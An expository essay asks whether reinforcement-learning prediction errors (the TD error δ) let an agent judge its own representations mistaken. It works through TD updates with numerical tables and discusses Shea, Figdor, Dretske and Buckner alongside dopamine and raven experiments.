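# Whether reinforcement-learning error signals let an agent judge its own representations to be wrong

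## The temporal-difference error and the question it raises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from a single number, the reward, that it receives after each step. The agent isn't told which action was right, so it has to find out by trying. Most methods have it keep a running prediction of how much reward lies ahead. When a prediction doesn't match what follows, the agent computes an error and uses it to change the prediction. The best-known error of this kind is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, written δ. Neuroscientists have found a signal that behaves much like it in the dopamine neurons of mammals, and they call it a reward prediction error.

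A person who finds an error in her own beliefs judges that she was wrong. Some philosophers think that a reinforcement learner does a very simple version of this when it computes the temporal-difference error, δ, because it finds one of its own representations mistaken. Others think that δ is just a subtraction that causes an adjustment, and that only the people observing the learner judge anything to be mistaken. Which view is right depends largely on what the subtraction compares, so the arithmetic comes first.

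### How the learner computes δ

The learner moves through a series of states. A state is whatever information the learner has about its situation at one step, such as the position on a chessboard or the fact that a tone is sounding. In each state it acts, receives a reward r (often zero), and arrives in the next state, s′. Its objective is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. Designers usually make distant rewards count for less with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so with γ = 0.5 a reward two steps further off counts for a quarter as much. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce a reward's weight.

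The value of a state is the total discounted reward the learner can expect after that state if it keeps choosing actions as it does now. A state's value can easily differ from its reward. *The Evaluative Mind* (Haas, 2023) gives the example of making coffee, where only the drinking is rewarding, but grinding the beans has a high value because the drinking depends on it.

The learner has no access to the true value of a state. It stores an estimate, V(s), which can start anywhere (zero will do), and corrects it after every step by two short formulas:

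δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

In the first formula, V(s) is the learner's prediction in state s. The sum r + γV(s′) is a second prediction of the same quantity, made one step later, after the reward r has arrived. The error δ is positive if the second prediction is higher than the first and negative if it is lower. The second formula moves the first prediction toward the second by a fraction α, the learning rate, which is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the second prediction replaces the first, and at α = 0.5 the update closes half the gap.

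The newer prediction combines the observed reward, r, with an estimate, V(s′). Correcting one estimate using another, without waiting for the final outcome, is called bootstrapping. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* contrasts it with Monte Carlo methods, which wait until the end of an episode and correct each estimate using the total reward that followed. Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) illustrates the difference with a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday he gives rain a 50% chance, and on Tuesday 75%. A TD method immediately raises the prediction for days like Monday, while a conventional method waits until Saturday and raises or lowers it depending on whether it rained.

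Correcting an estimate by a later estimate can work better than waiting for the outcome, and Sutton uses a board game to illustrate why. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. One day he reaches it from a position he has never seen before, and then wins by luck. A learner that goes by outcomes will associate the new position fully with winning, because a win is all that has ever followed it. A TD learner will mark the new position as bad, which is almost certainly right, because it relies on an estimate based on hundreds of games instead of the result of one.

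The learner described so far only predicts, but many designs add a second component that chooses actions. In an actor-critic system, the critic keeps the value estimates and computes δ, while the actor keeps, for each state, a set of tendencies to take one action or another. Both learn from the same δ. A positive δ means that things went better than the critic's estimate implied, and the actor becomes more likely to take that action in that state again. A negative δ makes the action less likely. The actor receives only this one number, whose sign and size don't specify what was wrong with its choice or what it should have done instead.

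### A light, a tone and then food

Suppose an animal or a program sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets food worth one unit of reward, which ends the trial. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1, and let both estimates, V(light) and V(tone), start at zero. On trial 1, the step from light to tone changes nothing, because no reward comes and both estimates are zero. When the food arrives after the tone, δ is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(tone) rises by half of that, to 0.5. On trial 2, the step from light to tone gives δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and V(light) rises to 0.25, although food has never directly followed the light. Trial 3 updates both estimates by the same rule. On trial 4, the experimenter withholds the food.

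| Trial | δ on the step from light to tone | V(light) afterwards | δ on the step after the tone | V(tone) afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no food) | 0.375 | 0.6875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

On trial 4, the learner predicts 0.875, no food comes, and V(tone) drops by half, as expected. But V(light) rises on the same trial, from 0.5 to 0.6875, because it is updated when the tone begins, before any food is missing. At that point V(tone) is still 0.875 from the trial before, so V(light) increases by half the difference between them. V(light) begins to fall on trial 5 (to 0.5625) if the food stays away, because V(tone) has come down by then.

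Whether the rise in V(light) was an error depends on whether the food will return, which the learner cannot know. If the experimenter has stopped the food for good, the true value of the light is now 0, and the update moved V(light) the wrong way. If the feeder jammed once and will work on every later trial, the true value is 1, so the rise was an improvement and the drop in V(tone) went the wrong way. The learner receives the same two numbers in both cases, +0.375 and −0.875. So δ measures how far an estimate lies from a reward plus another estimate, rather than how far it lies from the true value.

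Waiting for the outcome would not give the learner the true value either. A Monte Carlo learner with the same α would have both estimates at 0.875 after three trials and would halve both on the fourth. It would avoid the odd rise in V(light), but if the feeder had only jammed, both estimates would have moved in the wrong direction. *Temporal-Difference Learning* explains that the Monte Carlo target is itself an estimate, because it uses one sampled total in place of the expected total. The TD target is an estimate for that reason and also because it uses V(s′) in place of the next state's true value.

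Together, though, the two errors on trial 4, 0.375 and −0.875, sum to −0.5, which is the difference between the 0 that the trial delivered and the 0.5 that the learner predicted at the light. Sutton and Barto prove this in general: if the estimates do not change during an episode, the error that the final outcome reveals equals the discounted sum of the TD errors along the way. So by the end of the trial, the learner has the information that its prediction at the light was too high for this trial, but the one-step learner never applies the later error to the light. Sutton also describes a family of methods, TD(λ), that pass later errors back to earlier states, with more weight on recent ones. With λ = 1, which passes errors back at full strength, a learner that began trial 4 with the estimates in the table would have lowered V(light) to 0.25.

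Sutton and Barto call r + γV(s′) the "better estimate" and δ "a sort of error". Both phrases are reasonable descriptions of the method as a whole, because the newer prediction includes one more observed step than the old one, and Sutton proved that repeated updates of this kind converge on the correct predictions in certain special cases. But both phrases can be false of a single update, as in the example of the light if the food has gone for good.

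### What it is for a representation to be wrong

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Its correctness condition is what must be true for it to be correct, and when that condition fails, the state is a misrepresentation. For example, when a car's fuel gauge points to half, the correctness condition is that the tank is half full. If the tank is empty, the gauge misrepresents the fuel level.

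Representations are unusual among the things scientists study because they can be wrong. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, illustrates this by comparing a concept with an electron. His concept of an apple is still about apples even if he sometimes mistakenly applies it to wax fruit or a roundish pear. If an electron failed to attract a positively charged particle, physicists would take this as evidence against their theory of electrons, not as a mistake by the electron.

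If V(light) is a representation, the natural correctness condition is that it equals the discounted reward to be expected after the light. By that standard, V(light) = 0.6875 is a misrepresentation after trial 4 whether the food has gone, which makes it too high, or the feeder jammed, which makes it too low. Some would dispute this standard. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that reward signals are only evidence about a further quantity that the mind tries to estimate, much as retinal signals are evidence about an object's distance. He leaves open whether anything in the world makes such estimates accurate.

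A learner that evaluates things does not necessarily evaluate itself. V(light) is the learner's evaluation of the light as a good thing to meet. Haas argues from the success of reinforcement learning that minds fundamentally assess states of affairs as better or worse. Even if she is right, we can still ask whether the learner ever assesses V(light) as correct or incorrect. The learner could also be wrong in how it sorts stimuli. It must tell lights from tones to have an estimate for the light at all, but the update rule changes only the number that goes with the light and doesn't affect what the learner treats as a light.

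### Three claims that share a sentence

"The learner detected its mistake" can mean three different things. It may mean only that some state of the learner is wrong by a standard that an observer applies, which this report calls observer's error. It may mean that the system registers a discrepancy, meaning that it computes a mismatch between its own states and that the mismatch changes what it does or stores. Or it may mean that the agent evaluates its own state as mistaken, which is self-evaluation in the full sense.

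In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard imagines a frog in which a pebble triggers the state that flies normally trigger. Many theories count this as an error because of the state's evolutionary history, since flies made such states useful to the frog's ancestors. But the frog knows nothing about its ancestors and cannot compare their history with its present state. An observer who can see the frog, the pebble and the history can judge that the frog is wrong, but the frog cannot. Bickhard therefore asks for system-detectable error, which is representational error that the system itself can register.

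Registering a discrepancy can be very different from finding a mistake, as a thermostat shows. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, but its sensor has drifted and reads 20 when the room is at 17. The reading is wrong, but the thermostat registers no discrepancy because the reading matches the setting. Once the sensor is repaired and reads 17, the thermostat registers a discrepancy of three degrees and turns on the heating, even though the reading is now correct. Any fault is in the room's temperature, which is what the thermostat changes. In neither case does a mismatch lead the thermostat to revise its own reading.

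A TD learner goes a step further. Its δ changes V(s), one of the terms in the subtraction, in the direction that shrinks the mismatch. It revises the estimate to fit what came next, as one would revise a prediction that had turned out wrong. This is probably the best reason for thinking a TD learner is more than a thermostat with a memory. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* accordingly describes the critic's estimate as the thing "whose inaccuracy the prediction error signal indicates". Trial 4 doesn't fit that wording well. If the food had gone for good, the light's estimate was already too high, yet it received a signal of +0.375, which raised it further. A defender can reply that a signal may indicate inaccuracy and still be fallible, just as a smoke alarm indicates fire but sometimes goes off over burnt toast.

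Sutton and Barto's chapter has a good example of a person discovering a mistake. A driver leaves the office and expects to be home in 30 minutes. Twenty-five minutes later he is still stuck in traffic on the highway and expects to need another 25. The TD rule shifts his initial estimate from 30 minutes toward 50 without waiting for him to get home. This matches the driver's own revision. But the chapter also describes the driver as already knowing that his first estimate was too optimistic, and it is not obvious which term in the two formulas corresponds to that knowledge.

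Another drive in the same chapter shows what a person can do with such knowledge. On leaving the highway, the driver expects to need 15 more minutes, but he gets stuck behind a slow truck and needs 23. A Monte Carlo learner with α = 0.5 would raise its estimate by four minutes. Sutton and Barto remark that this is probably too large a change, since the truck was probably just bad luck. The learning rule doesn't assess its correction in this way, but the driver could. He can ask whether he estimated badly or was just unlucky, and leave the estimate unchanged if he was unlucky. Somebody in the learner's place on trial 4 could ask the same about the missing food, but the learner halves V(tone) in either case.

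An engineer could add a component that tracks how noisy the outcomes are and lowers α when they are very noisy, so that the learner would change its predictions only slightly after most slow trucks. One could describe that component as assessing the learner's corrections, or equally as registering one more discrepancy. Under the second description, the original question applies to the component too, so it would be premature to conclude that self-evaluation begins here.

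A more general doubt is that the subtraction works on stored numbers and would run the same way if they represented nothing, so it is unclear why its result should have anything to do with correctness. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* considers a similar objection to systems that check for discrepancies between the vehicles of representation, meaning the physical or computational states that carry a content. It replies by comparing such systems to proof procedures in logic, which also work only on the form of symbols. The results of a proof still bear on truth because the truth of the formulas depends systematically on their form. The comparison suits TD learning fairly well over the long run, where updates can bring the estimates into line with the rewards that follow. It suits a single update less well, because an ordinary TD update can raise the estimate for the light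 when no more food will ever come, whereas a valid step in a proof never leads from a truth to a falsehood.

Both sides can agree that a TD learner registers discrepancies and that an observer can often say when its estimates are wrong. They disagree about what else, if anything, self-evaluation requires, and there are four main views. Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, holds that the error signal already has content about another representation, namely that the expected reward differs from the feedback just received, and by how much. Buckner holds that an agent's capacity to detect its prediction errors, and to represent the world better afterwards, determines what its representations are about and therefore what counts as an error. Bickhard holds that the system itself must be able to detect the error in the course of its own activity, because nothing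 can be a representation for a system unless it can also turn out false for that system. The most demanding view is that an agent can evaluate itself as mistaken only if it understands that its states can be right or wrong. Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, attributes a closely related view to Josef Perner and Peter Carruthers, for whom metacognition requires an agent to apply concepts of mental states to its own mind.

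## The view that the error signal represents another representation as wrong

Shea bases his view on recordings from monkeys' brains. Computer scientists had devised the TD error to make programs learn, not to describe animals. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaques and found that the firing rose and fell much as δ does. Schultz, Dayan and Montague described the match in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997).

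The monkeys received squirts of juice without having to do anything. A cue, such as a light or a sound, came about a second before the juice. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* reports that dopamine neurons fired more when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned what the cue meant, the neurons responded to the cue instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped below its background rate at about the time the juice was due.

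The formula for δ gives the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1, the estimate for the cue after training is 1. The estimate for the time before the cue is 0, because the monkey can't tell when a cue will come.

| What happens | Firing | δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Juice without a cue | Rises at the juice | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Cue, then juice | Rises at the cue, no response to the juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the cue, 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the juice |
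| Cue, then no juice | Rises at the cue, drops when the juice is due | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the cue, 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 when the juice is due |

The juice is the same in the first two rows, so the neurons cannot simply be responding to reward. Later experiments gave further evidence that their responses match the formula. Eshel and colleagues (2015) found that expecting a reward subtracts from the neurons' response to it, as the formula requires. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) stimulated dopamine neurons when an expected reward arrived, and the animals then responded more strongly to the cue that came before it.

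In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Shea calls the evidence for reward prediction errors "as strong a scientific consensus as a philosopher could possibly hope for". Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman have since argued that dopamine also carries sensory prediction errors unrelated to reward, but they keep the reward prediction error in their account.

### Whether a value estimate represents anything

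Shea's claim is about the content of value estimates, so it assumes that they have content, which can be disputed. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of behaviourism, which tried to explain learning without mentioning the mind, and neuroscientists began to treat its value estimates as representations in the 1990s. Some philosophers still think that skilled action doesn't require representations. For example, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend radical enactivism, hold that the act of chasing and grasping a swirling leaf is directed at the leaf but doesn't represent it.

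Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, reply that enactivists have the wrong kind of representation in mind. Enactivists target something like a percept, whose task is to show how the world is. A large animal with many possible actions has a different problem, because it must compare outcomes before they happen, including those of actions it has never tried. A value estimate stands in for such an outcome. Rusanen and colleagues grant that feedback which merely causes a system to adjust itself need not represent anything. But they hold that a value estimate does represent an outcome, because the agent uses it to choose before the outcome happens.

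The second part of their argument is less favourable to Shea. They hold that the measure of success for these states is reward maximisation, not "veridicality", or truth to the world. If an estimate could only be useful or useless, it could not be too low.

But an estimate can be useful without being correct, and the learning rule then still moves it towards the correct value. Suppose the left of two levers always gives 1 and the right always gives 0.2, and an agent's estimates for them are 0.5 and 0.4. The agent presses the left lever every time, which is the best it can do, so better estimates wouldn't earn it more reward. Yet δ on the first press is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the errors continue until the estimate for the left lever is close to 1. This favours giving the estimate a correctness condition, but it doesn't give one to the agent's rewards. Rusanen and colleagues are surely right that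 two agents in the same world can have different reward functions without either function being more veridical.

### Shea's argument

Shea uses a simpler model than the one with the light and the tone. An agent chooses among actions that are rewarded immediately. It stores the average reward it expects from each action and uses these expectations to choose. Since no later state matters, δ is the reward received minus the reward expected. If the agent expects 0.4 from a lever and receives 1, then δ is 0.6, and with α = 0.5 the stored expectation rises to 0.7.

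The stored 0.4 represents the lever as delivering 0.4 on average. Shea gives the error signal two contents. The indicative content is a description, that the content of the stored expectation "differs from the current feedback, and by how much". The imperative content is an instruction to revise the expectation up or down in proportion. He calls such a signal a pushmi-pullyu, Ruth Millikan's name for a representation that describes and directs at once. For example, a parent who calls "dinner's ready" both reports a fact and tells the children to come.

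Shea then asks whether a signal with these contents is a metarepresentation. He sets this test: "A representational property must figure in M's correctness condition or satisfaction condition", where M is the candidate and a satisfaction condition is what would fulfil an instruction. A signal can therefore concern another representation and still fail. A driver who notices a crack in the glass of her fuel gauge is thinking only about the physical form of a representation. If she notices that the gauge reads too high, she is thinking about its content, and only this second thought passes the test.

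Both the descriptive part of the error signal and its instruction concern what the reward expectation represents. A δ of 0.6 is correct only if the reward that the expectation represents differs from the feedback by 0.6, and stating that condition requires mentioning the expectation's content. Carrying out this signal's instruction means making the expectation represent a larger reward.

Shea's metarepresentations are non-conceptual. They need only a correctness or satisfaction condition of the right kind, so the agent doesn't need a concept of a representation or of a mistake. This is the main reason his conclusion is surprising. As Shea notes in his introduction, many people regard metarepresentation as a particularly sophisticated achievement, and scientists still dispute whether species other than humans, dolphins and some primates have metacognition. Yet reward prediction errors occur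 in rodents and perhaps even in insects.

The argument is clearest for an agent that stores one number per action. A 2014 commentary on the paper points out that brains may instead work out many expectations as needed, partly by simulating what would happen. It would then be less clear what an error signal instructs the brain to revise, although the signal could still be about an expected reward.

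In ordinary TD learning, no reward arrives on the step from the light to the tone, so δ is just the difference between two value estimates. If Shea's account extends to this case, the signal represents a discrepancy between the contents of two representations. That discrepancy would be the same whether V(light) were too low or V(tone) too high. Only the instruction singles out V(light), because that is the estimate the update changes.

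### Whether the signal is only about the world

A deflationary reader of the same evidence can say that δ represents only the world. On this reading, a δ of 0.6 means that the reward was 0.6 higher than usual. The agent needs a stored expectation to compute δ, but δ is not about that expectation, just as a forecast of "five degrees warmer than usual" is about the weather and not the archive of past temperatures.

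The two readings coincide once the agent has learned what to expect, because the stored expectation then matches what usually happens, but they differ during learning. In the example of the tone and the food, δ at the food fell from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 over the first three trials. The second and third rewards were as large as the first, so neither was better than usual. The second and third signals are therefore false on the deflationary reading but true on Shea's, since the stored expectation fell short of the feedback by 0.5 and then by 0.25.

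A deflationist could answer that "usual" means a weighted average of past rewards that also includes the starting value of 0. This fits the numbers, but only because it describes how the agent arrived at its stored expectation. If the designer had started the expectation at 5, or if damage had changed it, the signal would depend on the new value rather than the history of rewards.

The deflationist could instead accept that the signal is false while the agent is learning. In a reply to critics of his later book, Shea says that ascribing content is worthwhile because correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. He gives the example of patients with delusions, whose lives go badly partly because they misrepresent the world. The deflationary reading does poorly by that standard, since each supposedly false signal brings the expectation closer to the truth and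 there is no failure to explain.

*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes a family of theories on which something is a representation because a sender produces it and a receiver adjusts its behaviour to it, where selection or learning has given each its function. The paper takes prediction errors to represent the discrepancy between a prediction and the state of affairs it predicts. In an actor-critic system, the error signal δ has two receivers. The critic's use of δ suits Shea's reading, on which it represents another representation as wrong, but for the actor's purpose it is enough that δ represents an action as having gone better than expected. If content depends on the receiver, the same δ may be about an estimate for the critic and about an action for the actor.

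A more radical deflationary view applies to all of these contents. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* argues that scientists ascribe content to a computational mechanism for pragmatic reasons, and that there is little point in asking whether its structures really represent what the description ascribes to them. If she is right, the expectation's content is a convenient gloss, and so is any content about it. Shea's reading could still be the more useful gloss. For instance, it readily explains Steinberg's result by saying that the artificial burst misrepresented the reward as exceeding the expectation, so the animals raised an expectation that had been accurate. But dopamine's effects on connections between neurons can also explain the result, without any mention of misrepresentation, and Egan would presumably deny that any further fact makes the first explanation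 the true one.

### Feelings of knowing and traffic lights

Shea's paper discusses deflationary readings in a section that also covers Joëlle Proust's and Peter Carruthers's work on metacognitive feelings. These are feelings about one's own thinking, such as the sense that a name is on the tip of one's tongue. Like error signals, they seem to be about a mental process, and they affect what a person does next by making her search her memory for longer or give up.

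Proust (2019) argues that people and other animals can reliably monitor their own cognitive activity without representing their mental states as mental states. She calls this procedural metacognition. In earlier work she compared the feelings involved to traffic lights, which stop or redirect traffic without giving any information about it. Carruthers is more sceptical, and explains the evidence from animals and children by first-order states, which are about the world.

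If δ worked like a traffic light, it would direct a change in the expectation without describing anything, so it would have only the imperative content that Shea attributes to it. It would still be a metarepresentation by Shea's definition, because having a satisfaction condition that concerns another representation's content is enough. Someone who denies that δ is a metarepresentation on the grounds that it only controls therefore has to reject Shea's definition as well as his description of the signal.

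A signal can also be about a mental process without being about its content if it tracks only properties of the vehicle, meaning the neural activity that carries the content. *How does metacognition work* describes the brain as predicting whether it will succeed at a task from how quickly, strongly and coherently the relevant neurons are firing. The brain doesn't need to inspect what the activity represents to make this prediction.

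The error signal seems different because its two inputs match in the amount of reward each stands for when the error, δ, is zero. Juice on the tongue and a stored expectation have different physical forms in the brain, and there is no reason to think that the two activities also match physically. It is hard to explain why this is the right point for the inputs to cancel without mentioning those amounts, though a sceptic can say that the brain is merely wired to cancel them there.

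In later work on inference, Shea uses Proust's notion of procedural metacognition to describe something between intellectual reflection and purely first-order processing. An error signal would fit naturally in this category. It would be about a representation, but the agent would not need to think about its own mind to have it.

### Describing a difference and finding a fault

In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor thinks that prediction errors are not representations because they are evaluations. Her main subject is predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on only the errors, but she also explicitly rejects Shea's proposal.

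One of Figdor's reasons concerns what error signals are for. A belief ought to match the world, though it sometimes fails to, whereas an error signal ought to encode such a failure. She doesn't want to treat discrepancies as a peculiar new kind of object for the signal to match. She also points out that a false theory can make true predictions, so the signal can push a model toward better predictions without representing the model as false. She describes the signal's content as "Discrepancy of this size in this direction" and treats talk of a signal indicating misrepresentation as a gloss on the processing.

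In Figdor's view, an evaluation can still go wrong by encoding a difference larger or smaller than the actual one. She calls it pessimistic if the encoded difference is too large and optimistic if it is too small. If an arm is missing its target by three centimetres and the signal encodes five, the signal is pessimistic and the person may overcorrect. She thinks such differences of direction and degree distinguish evaluations from states that are simply true or false.

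This doesn't convincingly separate evaluations from representations. A fuel gauge, which is a standard example of a representation, can also be wrong by varying amounts and in either direction. Discrepancies can be ordinary things to represent. Some pressure gauges measure the difference in pressure between two sides of a filter, and they are right when the reading equals that difference. Figdor's error signal is likewise right when it matches the discrepancy it measures. So her evaluations are representations in the broad sense, and much of her dispute with Shea is about the word "representation".

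Her use of the word "evaluation" doesn't show that the agent finds fault with itself, either. She attributes less content to the signal than Shea does, and a size and a direction don't amount to a judgment that a representation is wrong. Shea's wording is also weaker than it first appears, because on his account the signal represents the expectation as differing from the current feedback, and an expectation can differ from the feedback without being wrong.

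If a lever gives a reward of 1 on half of all presses and 0 on the rest, an agent that expects the average reward of 0.5 is exactly right. The error signal δ is still 0.5 after every win and −0.5 after every loss. Each signal is true on Shea's account, because the expectation does differ from the feedback by that amount. If the signal instead meant that the expectation was too low or too high, it would be false every time. Shea's claim about the signal's indicative content is therefore easier to defend than the stronger claim that the signal represents an estimate as wrong.

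The error signal's imperative content doesn't represent the expectation as wrong. A clerk may be instructed to change a ledger entry because it was false, or because a new payment has made an entry that was once correct out of date. Similarly, an instruction to raise an expectation is the same whether the expectation was wrong when it was formed or was correct then and circumstances have changed.

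A defender of the stronger view can argue that the feedback counts as the standard because the expectation is revised to fit the feedback and never the reverse. Rusanen and colleagues explain that designers do not let an agent update its own reward signal, since it could then treat whatever happened as maximally rewarding. But an error signal need not work this way. In predictive processing, the wider theory to which predictive coding belongs, the brain can remove an error either by revising its prediction or by moving the body until the input fits the prediction. When someone reaches for a light switch, the brain predicts how the arm will feel at the switch, and the arm moves until it feels that way. There was an error at the start, but the prediction wasn't wrong. In Shea's model the error always leads to a revised expectation, so it is more natural to call the revision a correction.

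The error signal is part of a process whose function is to make expectations accurate. An observer who knows this can reasonably describe a large δ early in learning as a sign that the expectation is wrong. But the agent has only the difference between the reward and its expectation, and an instruction to update the expectation. It gets both in the same form when its expectation is already accurate. For example, if a lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and the agent accurately expects 0.5, a win moves the expectation to 0.75 when the learning rate α is 0.5.

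## The view that correcting prediction errors settles what counts as a mistake

Shea assumes that a stored expectation represents an amount of reward, and asks what the error signal represents. Buckner asks the more basic question of how an internal state comes to represent anything at all. If he is right that this depends on how the agent would revise the state after failed predictions, then the agent's own learning sets the standard for when its representations are wrong.

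Buckner came to this view through a problem in an older theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who thought that learning from reward could give a neural state its content.

### Dretske's theory of recruitment

Dretske begins with indicators, which are neural states that tend to occur when some feature of the environment is present. Suppose a young bird has a state that tends to occur when a fly is nearby. At first the state has no effect on what the bird does. But pecking while in that state often gets the bird a meal, and reinforcement gradually makes the state cause pecking. In Dretske's terms, learning recruits the state because it indicates flies, so indicating flies becomes its function. If the state later occurs when no fly is nearby, it misrepresents.

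Dretske also wanted content to help explain behaviour. When the bird pecks, the state's occurrence is the triggering cause. The earlier correlation between the state and flies is the structuring cause, which explains why that state leads to pecking. Similarly, a finger on the switch explains why a lamp came on just now, while the electrician's wiring explains why that switch controls the lamp.

If Dretske's theory worked, reward could turn a mere correlation into something that can be wrong, and even a simple reinforcement learner would represent the world. Buckner objects that Dretske must say how closely an internal state has to correlate with the presence of flies during learning, and that any answer creates a problem for him.

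Dretske's early work required that a neural state N never occur without F, the thing it indicates, so that P(F|N) = 1. This settles what N is about, but it also means that the bird can't misrepresent anything while it is learning. It can do so only later, in a new environment where something else, such as a pellet, sets off N. Buckner finds this unrealistic because real learners make many mistakes during training and often settle for cues that are only fairly reliable. Their learning may also never finish. Experts keep improving for decades, which would leave no later period in which their errors could count as misrepresentation.

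Dretske later allowed an imperfect match, so the bird can make mistakes as it learns, but this makes it unclear what counts as a mistake. Suppose N occurs 100 times during learning, always in response to a small dark moving speck, and 90 of the specks are flies. We could say that N is about flies and was wrong ten times, or that it is about specks and was never wrong. Reward doesn't settle which is right, because specks also lead to food, only a little less often than flies do. Dretske saw that if a system has no determinate function, one can always excuse its errors by changing what it was supposed to indicate.

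### Content that depends on future revision

Buckner keeps the idea that learning gives a state its content, but he defines that content by the likely results of further learning. Take a representation N that currently indicates a set of features F in an environment E. N's forward-looking content is the property, F+, that N will probably come to indicate better in E if properly functioning error correction revises N at all. The probability must be systematic, so a freak series of revisions doesn't count.

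Buckner's example is his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been any better at telling cats from tigers, so her past gives no reason to say that her concept excluded tigers. But children in her position reliably learn the difference once they discover the mistake. Buckner concludes that her concept was already about cats and that she was wrong about the tiger. A reviewer asked why her concept might not develop into a concept of tigers instead. Buckner replies that it might, and that its content depends on which revision is much more likely in her environment. He also allows that a concept midway between the two could split.

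Buckner claims this only for forward-looking content. He thinks that evolution gives animals a simpler kind of content and that basic associative learning, of the sort Dretske described, may give them another. Forward-looking content builds on these in animals that can correct their predictions.

To explain how, he uses Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory. The model is a predictive autoencoder, a neural network that learns to predict its own next input. It receives a pattern of stimuli that other brain areas have already processed. A hidden layer with fewer units than the input compresses this pattern, and an output layer uses the compressed pattern to predict the next input. When that input arrives, the network computes how far off the prediction was. It then adjusts its connections, working backwards from the output, to make similar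 errors less likely.

Buckner's argument depends on the fact that the network needs no teacher. In supervised learning, an outside source gives the network the right answer on each trial. That source would already have to know what the network's representations were about, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

Two pressures shape the hidden layer. The first, predictive differentiation, makes its responses to two patterns less alike when the patterns lead to different outcomes. Buckner's example is William James, who could hardly taste the difference between claret and Burgundy until practice at predicting the label made small differences in taste seem large. The second, redundancy compression, makes the responses more alike when the patterns predict the same things. This saves room, since the hidden layer is too small to store every regularity separately. Buckner compares this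 with Oedipus discovering that Jocasta is his mother. Once he merges his two concepts, whatever he knew about his mother applies to Jocasta, and vice versa.

Under both pressures, the network's representations tend to settle on clusters of features that regularly occur together, such as the fur, whiskers and tail of a cat. Buckner calls these stable points attractor basins. A representation close enough to a basin will probably move closer as it is revised further, because moving away would cause more failed predictions. F+ is the property that the nearest basin corresponds to.

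This lets Buckner handle the case of a frog that snaps at pellets. The philosopher Jerry Fodor observed that he too sometimes swats at things that only look like flies, but that he can recover from the mistake, whereas frogs will go on snapping at pellets forever. If this is true of frogs, no amount of evidence would improve their ability to pick out flies, so Buckner says that the state controlling the tongue has no forward-looking content. By this standard, the frog isn't wrong about flies when it swallows a pellet.

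### The ravens and the peephole

Buckner wants the theory to help settle what animals represent. In earlier experiments, low-ranking chimpanzees tended to take food that a dominant rival couldn't see. Some researchers concluded that the chimpanzees represented what the rival saw. Sceptics answered that the chimpanzees needed to represent only the rival's line of gaze. Buckner predicts that an animal that really represents seeing should be able to learn new signs of it that have nothing to do with gaze.

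Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tested this with birds that hide food and often lose it to onlookers. *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* traces the idea to a proposal by Cecilia Heyes to let chimpanzees try on transparent and opaque goggles, and then see how they treat others wearing them. The raven experiment used peepholes instead. A raven received food in one of two adjoining rooms, under these conditions:

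| Condition | Windows between the rooms | Peephole | Competitor in the next room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | Open | Closed | Visible and audible |
| Non-observed | Covered | Closed | Audible only |
| Peephole | Covered | One open | None, but a hidden loudspeaker plays a raven's sounds |

Before the peephole trials, each raven learned to look through a peephole, watch a person hide cheese in the other room and then go in to find it. No raven had ever hidden food near an open peephole or seen another raven use one. Ten hand-raised ravens took part in the other two conditions, but one was afraid of the peepholes, so only nine took the peephole test.

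The ravens took longer to hide their food in the non-observed condition and went back more often to improve the hiding place. With the peephole open, they finished faster (P = 0.012) and went back less often (P = 0.024), much as they did when another raven could watch through a window. The differences between the peephole and observed conditions were not significant, but with nine birds and a P-value of 0.08 for the time taken, that is weak evidence that the ravens behaved the same way in both conditions.

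Buckner's explanation is redundancy compression. The ravens found that looking through a peephole, like having a clear view, let them steal food, so they came to treat the two situations as one. They then applied what they knew about a competitor with a clear view to a competitor behind a peephole. Buckner concludes that their representation was about seeing even before they knew about peepholes.

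Kuznar, Pavlic and colleagues (2020) offer a simpler explanation in *Deconstructing the Raven's Theory of Mind*. A raven hears another raven next door, in a room where some places have an unobstructed line to the hiding place. The other raven could be at one of those places, so the first raven hurries and leaves its food alone. This reasoning doesn't involve the concept of seeing. Kuznar and colleagues point out that the ravens could also hear a competitor in the non-observed condition, and that only the open line was missing. Henley and Povinelli make the same objection to a comparable experiment with apes.

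Neither explanation fits one result well. Only part of the room was visible through the open peephole, but the ravens as a group showed no significant preference for hiding food out of view. Bugnyar and colleagues suggest this may reflect a limit on what ravens understand about another's view. But if the ravens worked out the unobstructed lines, as Kuznar and colleagues suggest, they should also have known where the food would be safe.

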